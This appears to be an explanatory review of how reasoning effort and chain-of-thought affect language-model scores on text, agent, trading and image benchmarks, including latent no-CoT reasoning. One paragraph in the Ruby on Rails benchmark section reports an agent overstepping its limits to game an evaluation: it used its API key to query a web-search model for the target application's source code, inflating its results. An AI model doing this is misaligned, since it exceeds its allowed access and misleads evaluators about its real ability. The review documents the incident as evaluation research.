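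Greenblatt's later post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), tested questions that chain several facts together, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall the age and then use it to recall the element, without writing the age down. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and did better than the newer Opus 4.5, so newer models aren't always better at this.

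GPT-6 Astra is far better at this than earlier models. In September 2026, the researcher Subramani put 24 prompts to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times each, and told both models to give the final answer as their first token. The service reported no reasoning tokens on any of the 540 samples per model. Four of the prompts form a graded series. Each identifies a city in a different way. The model has to recall which inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the element with that atomic number.

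| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river through Ulm" replaces "the Danube" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "Albert Einstein's birth city" replaces "Ulm" | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as expected if it works through the links and has limited room to do so. Subramani makes a similar argument against hidden reasoning, because a model that was secretly writing out its steps shouldn't fail the hardest of these questions. The test is small and informal. Twenty attempts at one question show only how reliably a model answers that question, and 24 hand-written prompts are weak evidence for a general claim. But Subramani invented many of the prompts, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their answers.

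*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* is more systematic and covers 37 benchmarks. Without written steps, Astra solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 39% for GPT-5.5, and 89% of GPQA Diamond, against 64%. Qwen3-8B needed an average of 7,451 tokens per question to reach 59% on GPQA. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles presented as text, Astra scored 92%, against 28% for GPT-5.5. Sudoku improved only from 25% to 31%, and Astra solved just 15% of KenKen number puzzles, which also need many dependent deductions. Filler still helped in competition mathematics, where 500 counting tokens raised Astra's score by 12.4 points, but 10 filler tokens lowered its score on one test of strategic scheming by 14.2 points.

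The post also tries to express these results as a time horizon, meaning how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at it half the time. The earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. The usual method gave 2.5 hours for Astra, with no meaningful upper limit, because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks and the set had too few long tasks. The researchers added 10 imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* notes that UK AISI had estimated 30 minutes using mathematics alone.

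One reader objected, and it seems rightly, that the data don't justify assuming zero on the longer tasks and support only an estimate "north of 8 minutes". Estimates for individual benchmarks range from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage, so a single figure is more misleading than informative. The raw scores are better evidence that Astra can do much more without writing out its reasoning than GPT-5.5 could.

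It is unclear why Astra can do this. Raschka discusses reports that it is a looped transformer, a design that sends each token through the same layers more than once. If so, it can take more consecutive steps before it writes anything. Subramani believes the increase over older models is less than a factor of two, which looks too small to explain the results by itself, but suspects that looping also helps in another way. In an ordinary transformer, a fact that emerges in a late layer can reach the early layers only as a written token. A second pass lets the early layers use that fact immediately, and carries far more information than one token can. Subramani says OpenAI attributes the results to the model's greater intelligence, not its architecture. If looping is responsible, two models with zero reported reasoning tokens may have done quite different amounts of sequential computation before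 answering.

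## How much does reasoning change scores on text and agent tasks?

Turning reasoning on can raise a score by more than 70 points or lower it by a few. The effect depends on the task, the model and how much extra reasoning the setting produces.

### Large gains in mathematics, small ones in bug fixing

DeepSeek tested its V4 models in all three modes on the same benchmarks. The table shows the percentage scores that *DeepSeek-V4* reports for the larger model, V4 Pro.

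| Benchmark | Non-think | Think High | Think Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apex Shortlist (very hard mathematics) | 9.2 | 85.5 | 90.2 |
| HMMT February 2026 (student mathematics competition) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad multiple-choice test) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
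| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| MCPAtlas (using many tools) | 69.4 | 74.2 | 73.6 |

The largest gains are in mathematics and programming, where steps depend on earlier ones, which fits the argument about effective depth. Scores on agent tasks rose by only 4 to 9 points. A reasoning trace may add less there because an agent in Non-think mode already gets many of its intermediate steps by running commands and reading the results.

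Reasoning improved factual recall, but unevenly. On SimpleQA-Verified, Think High added only 1.2 points, while Think Max added another 11.7. The smaller V4 Flash rose from 23.1% to 28.9% with Think High and 34.1% with Think Max. A long trace may let a model recall related facts and use them to check its candidate answers, though DeepSeek didn't test this.

The mathematics gains probably overstate the effect of the reasoning trace, because Non-think had a much smaller context window (8,000 tokens). DeepSeek's mathematics prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the model had to fit its visible working into that window. The HMMT scores suggest that this limit mattered. V4 Flash beat the larger V4 Pro by 40.8% to 31.7% in Non-think mode, but lost by 91.9% to 94.0% with Think High. In Non-think mode, V4 Pro may have written longer solutions and run out of room more often. The Think Max scores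 are also hard to compare, because V4 Pro got a different mathematics prompt in that mode, which asked for a rigorous proof.

### The same step up can bring 15 points or nothing

Independent benchmarks from autumn 2026 cover newer models at several effort levels. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business data tasks such as forecasting and compliance. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measures how reliably models answer easy questions, and its strictest score requires models to succeed repeatedly across a family of related questions. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can pick the meaning of a word in context, and *CLASHarness* (2026) tests agents on operating a computer.

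| Benchmark | Model | Effort | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Argo-Bench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low to extra-high | +26.9 |
| *Argo-Bench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low to medium | +8.6 |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Claude Fable 5.1 | Low to max | +17.2 |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low to max | +2.0 |
| *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* | GPT-5 Nano | Low to its best level | +7.3 |
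| *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* | GPT-5.5 | Low to extra-high | +0.6 |
| *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* | Grok 4.3 | Low to high | −0.2 |
| *CLASHarness* | Claude Opus 5 | Low to high | +1.7 |

Some gains were small because the model already scored high at low effort. GPT-5.5 picked the right meaning 95.0% of the time at low effort, which left little room to improve, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano started at 77.0%. A high starting score doesn't explain the small gain for Opus 5.5 on *Humanity's First Exam*, where it scored 61% on the strict measure at low effort and 63% at max, with a margin of error of almost 8 points. Its average trace grew from 252 tokens to 5,162. Fable 5.1 wrote traces of similar length at max and gained 17 points.

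On *Argo-Bench*, the models also improved at different effort levels. For Opus 5.5, moving up from low to medium effort added 17.0 points, while the next two steps, to high and then extra-high, added only 5.9 and 4.0. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 14.9 points from medium to high and 11.5 from high to extra-high. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no detectable gain above medium, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved only at extra-high. An evaluator who compared only medium with high would therefore find a large effect for Sonnet, a modest one for Opus and none for the other two.

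Opus 5 showed no clear difference in success on computer-use tasks between high and low effort. It succeeded on 33 tasks only at high effort and on 23 only at low effort, a gap that chance could easily produce.

Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee a better score, even when a model has plenty of room to improve. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment in agents that run experiments, the Claude 5.5 models' scores rose steeply as they reasoned more. Qwen3.8 also reasoned at length, but its score stayed low.

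### The Ruby on Rails benchmark

The team behind Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications, runs one of the more detailed comparisons of effort levels on agents. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) gave each model 20 requests for new features in an existing application called Fizzy. Each model attempted every request three times at each effort level, for 60 runs per level. All models used the same harness with a single command-line tool, and hidden tests checked the results (Ruby on Rails, *Rails is built for AI*).

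| Model | Default → highest effort | Runs solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium → max | 35% → 53% | $150 → $398 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Medium → max | 0% → 27% | $1.69 → $29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium → max | 18% → 28% | $45 → $221 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Medium → max | 10% → 20% | $158 → $782 |
| Claude Opus 5 | High → max | 25% → 32% | $591 → $902 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | High → max | 12% → 17% | $23 → $33 |
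| Grok 4.6 | High → extra-high | 15% → 17% | $254 → $395 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | High → max | 32% → 32% | $548 → $1,146 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium → high | 28% → 23% | $175 → $191 |

The total cost of running these nine models rose from about $1,950 to $4,100. Fable 5.1 accounted for more than a quarter of the total at max effort. Its median run took 45 minutes instead of 23, but it solved as many runs as before and failed the same checks on the same tickets.

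With 60 runs, each success adds 1.7 points to the score, so many of these changes could be due to chance. The team doesn't give margins of error for them. If all runs were independent, the 95% margin would be about 17 points for Astra's 18-point gain and 16 points for Gemini's 5-point loss. Only Luna's gain would be far outside its margin. The true margins may be wider, because three attempts at the same ticket tend to succeed or fail together, or narrower, because both settings used the same tickets. In an earlier post on smaller tasks, Ruby on Rails (2026) called three runs per task a compromise between runtime and accuracy, and reported that Fable 5.1 had done better in preliminary runs than in the official one.

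The higher setting also increased reasoning much more for some models than for others. OpenAI's models used about three to eight times as many reasoning tokens per step, while Claude Opus used about 60% more, Grok 25% more and Gemini 3% more. Gemini's result is therefore almost no evidence of whether reasoning helps. Claude and Grok also started from high effort, while OpenAI's models started from medium.

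Higher effort changed how Luna worked as well as how long it reasoned. At medium effort it took 19 steps, guessed and stopped after about three minutes. At max it took 90 steps and ran the test suite five times as often. Medium effort had been enough for simpler work in the first *Agents on Rails* report (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), where Luna solved 73% of runs on 21 small tasks. A model can thus get a respectable score on short tasks and zero on longer ones at the same effort level.

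In the first round, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash solved 7 runs (12%) at default effort and 22 (37%) at max effort. Kryukov and colleagues then read the logs and found that in 22 of the 60 max-effort runs, the agent had used the API key for its own model to call a web-search model and ask it for Fizzy's source code. Those runs included 14 of the 22 solved runs. After the team blocked this route, the gain from max effort fell from 25 percentage points to 5.

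### Why an older study found no benefit

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about reasoning effort. The project ran 21,730 agent attempts across nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, which cost about $40,000. For four models, the researchers compared two reasoning settings on the same tasks with the same agent software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 ran with no reasoning and with high reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini ran at low and high effort.

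More reasoning raised accuracy in 15 of 36 comparisons and left it equal or lower in the other 21. The paper's abstract describes this as reasoning "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. If reasoning effort had no effect and ties were rare, accuracy would rise in about 18 of the 36 comparisons, so the count is better evidence that the benefit was inconsistent than that reasoning did harm.

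The "high" setting for Claude, which was involved in two thirds of the comparisons, was also small. It was a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, the default in the software the researchers used to call the models. In the Rails test, the big gains came from models that increased their reasoning several-fold. The leaderboard's models also date from 2025, and developers have since trained models much more heavily on long agent tasks. The two results do partly agree. In both, some models gained a lot from more reasoning and others gained nothing, and the Rails gains were concentrated in one developer's models.

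Kapoor and colleagues also found that accuracy and token use were positively correlated across models on six of the nine benchmarks. This doesn't mean that a given model will improve if it uses more tokens, because the models that use more tokens may be better in other ways.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

The best-known argument against reasoning models came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust:

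- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap two rows of coloured pieces by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing:** ferry pairs of people across a river in a small boat without leaving anyone in forbidden company.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a target pattern.

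"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles of varying difficulty, using 25 samples at each difficulty and up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, the non-thinking versions did at least as well as the thinking ones and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard ones, accuracy fell to zero with or without it.

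The collapse looked like a limit on reasoning itself for two more reasons. As puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter reasoning traces, though they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, so the model only had to carry it out, accuracy still fell at about the same number of disks.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test. The reply's clearest point is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the graders counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. So those scores are meaningless, but unsolvable puzzles don't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

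The reply's argument about output limits is weaker, because accuracy collapsed at around 8 disks, well before the limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a full list of moves takes about 2,600 tokens for 8 disks, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13, and only the last exceeds the limit. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that models stop before they have to, citing an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures, but not those in which a model wrote an illegal move.

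Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for firm statistics. This is good evidence that the models knew the algorithm. But the puzzle is a standard programming exercise with solutions widely available online, so writing the program is poor evidence that they could work through the moves themselves.

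Occasional errors could produce much of the apparent collapse, even if a model is equally accurate at every move. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time and cannot correct mistakes would finish a 5-disk puzzle (31 moves) in 73% of attempts and an 8-disk puzzle (255 moves) in 8%. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such an error. Qwen3-4B without thinking solved the first 22 moves of a 7-disk puzzle correctly, then placed a disk on a smaller one at move 23. It continued and announced success at move 63, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

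Later studies took the objections into account. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, and stopped at 8 disks. *LEAD* (2026) gave models the best strategy in the prompt and asked them to list every move and the position after it without using tools. It mainly studies how to stop mistakes from building up, for example by showing the model only the current position and asking for one move at a time.

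None of these studies covers a model from late 2026. The closest evidence is GPT-6 Astra's score of at least 98% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games when the harness kept its reasoning. The games require a player to discover the rules, which is arguably harder than following known ones, but they don't require a list of hundreds of moves in a single reply. Still, the score makes it hard to argue that reasoning models in general break down on unfamiliar puzzles.

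### More reasoning didn't reliably improve trading

*The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested models on predicting which stocks will rise, a task with much noisier feedback than puzzles, whose answers a program can check immediately. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, a model scored the same 100 American companies. A simulated portfolio bought the 10 with the highest scores, bet against the 10 with the lowest, and held each position for five days. Each purchase or sale cost 0.1%. The models saw numerical data, news that named the companies, or news with the names removed.

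The main comparison was between low reasoning and the lowest available setting, which was none for DeepSeek-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna and minimal for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each of the three models was tested with three kinds of input, and all nine tests were inconclusive. Six estimates were positive and three negative, and every margin of error included both useful gains and real losses. The largest estimate, for DeepSeek with numerical data, was a gain of 6.2 hundredths of a percentage point per day, with a 95% interval from −7.2 to +19.6. Over 250 trading days, that interval runs from a loss of 18 percentage points to a gain of 49. The study found no reliable benefit from low reasoning, but the results don't rule out a large one.

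The result for Luna is weaker still because its tests compared no reasoning with almost none. Luna used 371,323 reasoning tokens on the study's roughly 4,000 low-effort requests, or about 90 per request to score 25 stocks. With reasoning on, DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 reasoning tokens per request.

Chen and Wang found one clear sign of harm when they repeated the test three times on 48 of the days. For DeepSeek with anonymous news, low reasoning lowered returns by 9.0 hundredths of a point per day (interval −16.2 to −1.8), and all three repetitions showed a loss. But the full-year estimate for the same setting was slightly positive, so the harm may be specific to those days. Maximum reasoning didn't beat no reasoning with any of the three inputs.

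The models also had little skill at predicting stocks for reasoning to improve. After costs, 13 of the 18 portfolios lost money on average, so these results may reflect the difficulty of predicting stocks from this data more than the effect of reasoning. *Quant-Arena* (2026), in which agents design trading strategies, may also be weak evidence about reasoning. The highest effort level gave the best score for three of its nine models but not for the other six, such as Claude Opus, which scored 44.3 at medium and 41.4 at max. Each model had about four levels, so if effort made no difference, the highest level would score best by chance for about two of the nine.

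### How extra reasoning can hurt

**Overthinking** means a model keeps reasoning after it has found a good answer, which wastes tokens and sometimes replaces the answer with a worse one. Shojaee and colleagues extracted the candidate solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces to see where the correct ones appeared. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-difficulty puzzles, it tended to find a correct solution late, after exploring wrong ones, so stopping early would have lowered accuracy.

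A simple model shows why easy tasks are most at risk. Let p be the accuracy of a first answer, f the chance that more reasoning fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. The new accuracy is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

Suppose f is 20% and b is 2%. If the model starts at 50%, more reasoning raises its accuracy to 59%. If it starts at 95%, accuracy falls to 94.1%, because the model has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. These numbers are made up, but they fit the pattern in the word-meaning test, where GPT-5 Nano gained seven points and the stronger Grok 4.3 lost less than one point.

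**Distraction** occurs when a model reasons at length about material that is barely relevant to the answer. Chen and Wang suggest that models may give too much weight to weak evidence in news stories when they reason for longer. Their repeated test fits this idea, since low reasoning reduced DeepSeek's result by 8.5 and 9.0 hundredths of a point per day with the two kinds of news but by only 0.5 with numerical data. They didn't alter the content of the traces, so they can't confirm the cause.

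**Running out of tokens** is the easiest problem to fix. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at high effort with a limit of 24,000 tokens for the reasoning trace and the answer together. A reply cut off during the trace gave no readable answer. Agents can also reach limits on steps, time or spending. *CLASHarness* allowed 20 steps per task, and Claude Opus 4.8 hit that limit in 0.8% of attempts at low effort and 6.2% at high effort. In the Rails test, two of Fable's max-effort runs reached the 90-minute limit and three of Muse's reached the $60 spending limit.

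An evaluator can find interrupted attempts in the logs and rerun them with a larger budget, as *SciResearch-Eval* did for Opus 5.5 by doubling the budget. Readers of a published score often can't check whether attempts were interrupted. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked the test conditions for developers' announced results on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and found that many of the announcements didn't report any limit on tokens, turns or time.

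## Does reasoning help as much when the question involves an image?

Reasoning usually helps on image questions, but the gains are less dependable than on mathematics or programming problems in text. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 multimodal models with thinking on and off, and the effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 15.7 points to a loss of 2.1. A model has to read the picture correctly before it can reason about it, and longer reasoning may not improve that step.

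### A misread bar survives flawless arithmetic

*ThinkWise* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides answering a question about an image into perception, which extracts the relevant information from the image, and textual reasoning, which draws conclusions from it. Suppose a bar chart shows a company's sales as £40 million in 2024 and £52 million in 2025, and a user asks by what percentage sales grew.

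| Step | Model reads the chart correctly | Model misreads one bar |
|---|---|---|
| Read the 2024 bar | 40 | 40 |
| Read the 2025 bar | 52 | 58 |
| Subtract | 12 | 18 |
| Divide by 40 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Answer | 30% | 45% |

Every calculation in the right-hand column is correct, but the model misread the bar before it began calculating. Rechecking the arithmetic would still give 45%, so the model could correct the error only by looking at the bar again.

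Perception therefore limits what reasoning can achieve. If a model reads everything it needs from the image with probability v, and then reasons correctly with probability r, its accuracy is about v × r (ignoring lucky guesses). With v at 70%, raising r from 60% to 95% raises accuracy from 42% to 66.5%, but better reasoning alone cannot raise it above 70%. If the longer trace also made the model read the image less reliably, and v fell to 60%, accuracy would be 57% with r still at 95%.

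*VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the difficulty lies in perception. Its puzzles show a 3 × 3 grid of photographs with one missing. The model has to find the rule, such as a steadily rising number of objects in each row, and choose the missing photograph from four options. When the researchers replaced the photographs with descriptions such as "3 blue globes", GPT-5's accuracy rose from 50% to 85% on puzzles with a rule about one attribute, and from 37% to 66% on puzzles involving several attributes. The logic was the same, so most of the improvement probably came from not having to read the photographs.

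GPT-5 counted the objects in a single photograph correctly 94.2% of the time, but got their orientation right only 49.6% of the time. Each puzzle contains 12 photographs, including the answer options. If counting errors were independent, GPT-5 would count the objects correctly in all 12 photographs only 49% of the time.

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in other models. The researchers turned the intermediate steps of mathematics and logic problems into short questions, some about the picture and some answerable from text alone. Models scored about 20% lower on the picture questions.

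### PatternEval: 25 models with thinking on and off

Wang and colleagues' July 2026 benchmark, PatternEval, has 2,415 image questions. 1,181 test perception, such as recognising or locating objects, 579 involve reading text or charts, and 655 require knowledge or reasoning. Each of the 25 model configurations answered every question in both reasoning and non-reasoning modes, with the other available settings unchanged. One AI judge marked the answers against reference answers, and another checked them for four kinds of fault. Neither judge assessed the separate reasoning trace.

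The table gives percentages for eight of the models. The changes come from the unrounded scores.

| Model | Accuracy, thinking off → on | Change | Faulty replies, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2 → 74.9 | +15.7 | 5.0 → 0.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.7 → 44.4 | +13.6 | 35.7 → 12.5 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 70.4 → 83.5 | +13.1 | 11.4 → 2.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 66.5 → 73.2 | +6.7 | 49.6 → 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.1 → 67.7 | +6.6 | 22.1 → 3.6 |
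| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 48.2 → 48.9 | +0.7 | 41.5 → 10.7 |
| Mimo-v2.5 | 55.0 → 55.5 | +0.4 | 24.9 → 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 25.2 → 23.1 | −2.1 | 75.9 → 69.0 |

Thinking raised accuracy for 24 of the 25 models, with a median gain of 6.4 points. The exception, Qwen3.5-0.8B, is very small, and the six larger Qwen3.5 models gained between 5.0 and 9.1 points. If the two runs of each model were independent, a difference of less than about 2.5 points could be due to chance. Mimo's gain and Qwen3.5-0.8B's loss are both smaller than that, though a paired analysis of the same questions might be more precise.

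### Four kinds of faulty reply

The second judge looked for problems in how the model presented its answer, and counted a reply as faulty if it had at least one. A wrong answer alone did not count as a fault.

| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought leakage | Draft thinking or self-correction appears in the final answer | The model writes that an object faces left, then looks again and changes to right |
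| Response repetition | The model needlessly repeats a sentence, idea or conclusion | It names a painting and its artist in a heading, then lists both again |
| Logical contradiction | Two incompatible claims remain in the answer | It counts six circles, then lists three on the left and four on the right |
| Performative reasoning | The model presents an analysis that doesn't support its conclusion | It picks a button because of the "layout", without mentioning any text, colour or icon |

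Models with high fault rates didn't all have the same main fault. With thinking off, Kimi-K2.6 leaked draft thinking in 47.4% of its replies and gave performative reasoning in 0.5%, while GPT-5 Nano leaked draft thinking in 2.1% and gave performative reasoning in 28.2%. Fault rates also didn't track accuracy. Without thinking, Kimi-K2.6 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5.5 but gave about ten times as many faulty replies.

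The leakage is much like that of text-only hybrid models with thinking turned off. Part of the gap between modes arises because a model in thinking mode can put its deliberation in the trace, which the judge doesn't see. When a contradiction occurs within leaked thinking, the judge counts only the leakage. Qwen3.5-0.8B leaked less with thinking on (13.5% of replies instead of 32.2%), but its contradictions rose from 26.9% to 34.5%. Some of that rise may be due to the counting rule, since less leakage can leave fewer contradictions uncounted.

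As in text-only hybrids, reducing leakage can lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained the non-thinking mode of Qwen3-VL-4B with a reward for correct answers alone. Its accuracy on PatternEval rose from 45.7% to 48.1%, but its share of faulty replies also rose, from 44.2% to 51.6%. When they added a small penalty for faults, the share of faulty replies fell to 38.5% and accuracy was 47.3%. On ten other benchmarks, the model averaged 76.0% with the penalty and 77.9% without it. The gap was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model (78.9% and 79.6%). Wang and colleagues suggest that a small model may need the wordy, exploratory text that the penalty discourages.

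### Why the fault rates don't describe ordinary use

PatternEval's main limitation is how its questions were selected. The researchers collected replies to a large pool of questions and looked for recurring faults, paying special attention to difficult cases in non-thinking mode. They then added related questions, favouring the categories where replies varied most. They call the result a stress test and don't present its fault rates as estimates for everyday use.

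Selecting questions this way can create a gap between the modes even when they are equally reliable. Suppose each mode gives faulty replies to 100 out of 1,000 questions, with no overlap between the two sets. A test made only of the questions that non-thinking mode handled badly would show a fault rate of 100% for non-thinking mode and 0% for thinking mode. PatternEval's selection was much less extreme, but it biases the results in the same direction. Kimi-K2.6's 49.6% therefore isn't an estimate of how often its users see a faulty reply. The accuracy gains may also be too large, because wrong answers tended to contain more faults.

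The judge is another source of error. The researchers compared several AI judges with human labels on 2,500 replies, using F1, a score that falls when a judge misses faults or reports ones that aren't there. The judges scored 90% to 95% on leakage and 82% to 88% on repetition, but only 56% to 63% on contradiction and 42% to 65% on performative reasoning. The judge they chose, Seed-2.0-Pro, was also one of the 25 models in the test. It had one of the lowest fault rates without thinking (6.9%), and a preference for its own style may have contributed.

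### Accuracy can peak before the trace ends

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes during a trace by interrupting three open reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks and making them answer immediately. On four image benchmarks, accuracy rose early in the trace, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak, which cancelled almost all of the improvement over answering directly.

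The researchers then had GPT-5 classify the mistakes that one of the models, Vision-R1, made after a full trace. It classified 55% as perception errors, such as misreading a chart, 33% as logic errors, and the rest as knowledge errors.

They also counted a mistake as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier interruption. They take these mistakes as a sign that the model was reasoning correctly at first and that further reasoning led it to the wrong answer. This measure is generous, as they acknowledge, because every interruption gives the model another chance to be right. On a question with four options, a model that guessed independently at each of five interruptions would be right at least once 76% of the time. The fall in average accuracy is better evidence because it is based on one answer per question at each point.

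Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to "visual forgetting", in which the model relies less on the image as its trace grows. The image received almost none of the model's attention by the end of the trace. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern on four benchmarks. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens, then declined as attention to the model's own text grew. Jin and colleagues also found the pattern in the wording of traces, where remarks about checking the image became steadily rarer. Remarks about checking the reasoning were most common in the middle.

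*Look on Demand* (2026) points out that part of this decline is dilution, because the text keeps growing while the number of image tokens stays the same. If a model spread its attention equally over 1,000 image tokens and 250 text tokens, the image would get 80%. With 4,000 text tokens, it would get 20%. A smaller share isn't necessarily harmful, because once a model has written down that the 2025 bar is 52, it can use that number without looking at the chart again. But if it misread the bar as 58, it could reuse the wrong number just as readily.

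Tian and colleagues tested their explanation by showing the model the image again at four points in the trace. This raised accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. Inserting a reminder to look back at the image also helped, but less. They call visual forgetting the fundamental cause of the problem, which seems too strong for an effect of this size. The result does suggest that showing the image again can correct some errors that more text would not.

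### Thinking helped on VisRes Bench and hurt on face matching

Reasoning looks more helpful on VisRes Bench. At the first level, models match a missing patch or complete a partly hidden scene. The second level uses the grid puzzles with a rule about one attribute, and the third uses puzzles that combine several attributes. Guessing would score 25% at every level. The table shows accuracy in percent.

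| Model | Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Thinking off → on | 23.6 → 31.2 | 28.3 → 46.8 | 24.0 → 31.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Thinking off → on | 23.2 → 28.2 | 24.1 → 37.2 | 23.5 → 26.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | Thinking off → on | 23.9 → 29.2 | 26.7 → 39.2 | 25.2 → 25.2 |
| GPT-5 | Low → high effort | 31.4 → 32.6 | 47.0 → 49.8 | 32.9 → 34.4 |

Thinking helped every model at every level except MiMo-VL at Level 3, although Malagurski Törtei and colleagues conclude that it helped in every case. Many of the other scores are close to chance. People averaged about 90% at Level 1, while none of these models reached a third. The large gains are at Level 2, where finding the rule takes several steps but only one attribute of each photograph matters.

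Higher image resolution helped GPT-5 more than extra reasoning. In a separate test, raising the resolution from 512 to 2,048 pixels per side improved its score by 11.3 points at Level 1 and 8.4 at Level 3. Raising reasoning effort from low to high added 1.2 and 1.5 points, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two tests had different starting scores.

Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs*, found much worse results on simpler tasks. Models had to match a face or a printed word to one of four pictures, find it in a 2 × 2 grid, or mark where its parts were. They used original images, versions with blur or noise, and heavily stylised versions, giving 18 comparisons per model. The thinking variants they tested came from one family, InternVL3.5.

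The 8-billion-parameter model did worse with thinking in all 18 comparisons. Its accuracy at finding an original face in the grid fell from 81.8% to 29.3%. With thinking, the 14-billion-parameter model scored higher in seven comparisons, lower in ten and the same in one. Its score for marking facial features on the original images rose from 49.4% to 85.0%, but its accuracy at finding a word in the grid fell from 71.3% to 44.0%.

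Some of these failures probably have causes other than perception. The smaller model's accuracy at matching original faces was 18.8% without thinking and 4.0% with it. Guessing without seeing the pictures would give about 25%. A score of 4% suggests that many replies didn't end in a valid choice, or that the model systematically picked the lookalikes among the wrong options. An evaluator would have to read the replies to tell which.

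### The effect depends on the task, the model and its training

The studies disagree partly because they used different tasks. Jin and colleagues asked 14 non-reasoning models to answer 12 kinds of image task either directly or step by step. Working step by step improved average results by 6.1% in mathematics, 4.9% on questions about several images and 2.9% in science. It lowered them by 4.8% in counting objects, 4.6% in locating them and 3.3% on questions that combine an image with outside knowledge. The VisRes grid puzzles resemble the tasks that improved, while matching faces is more like counting and locating objects.

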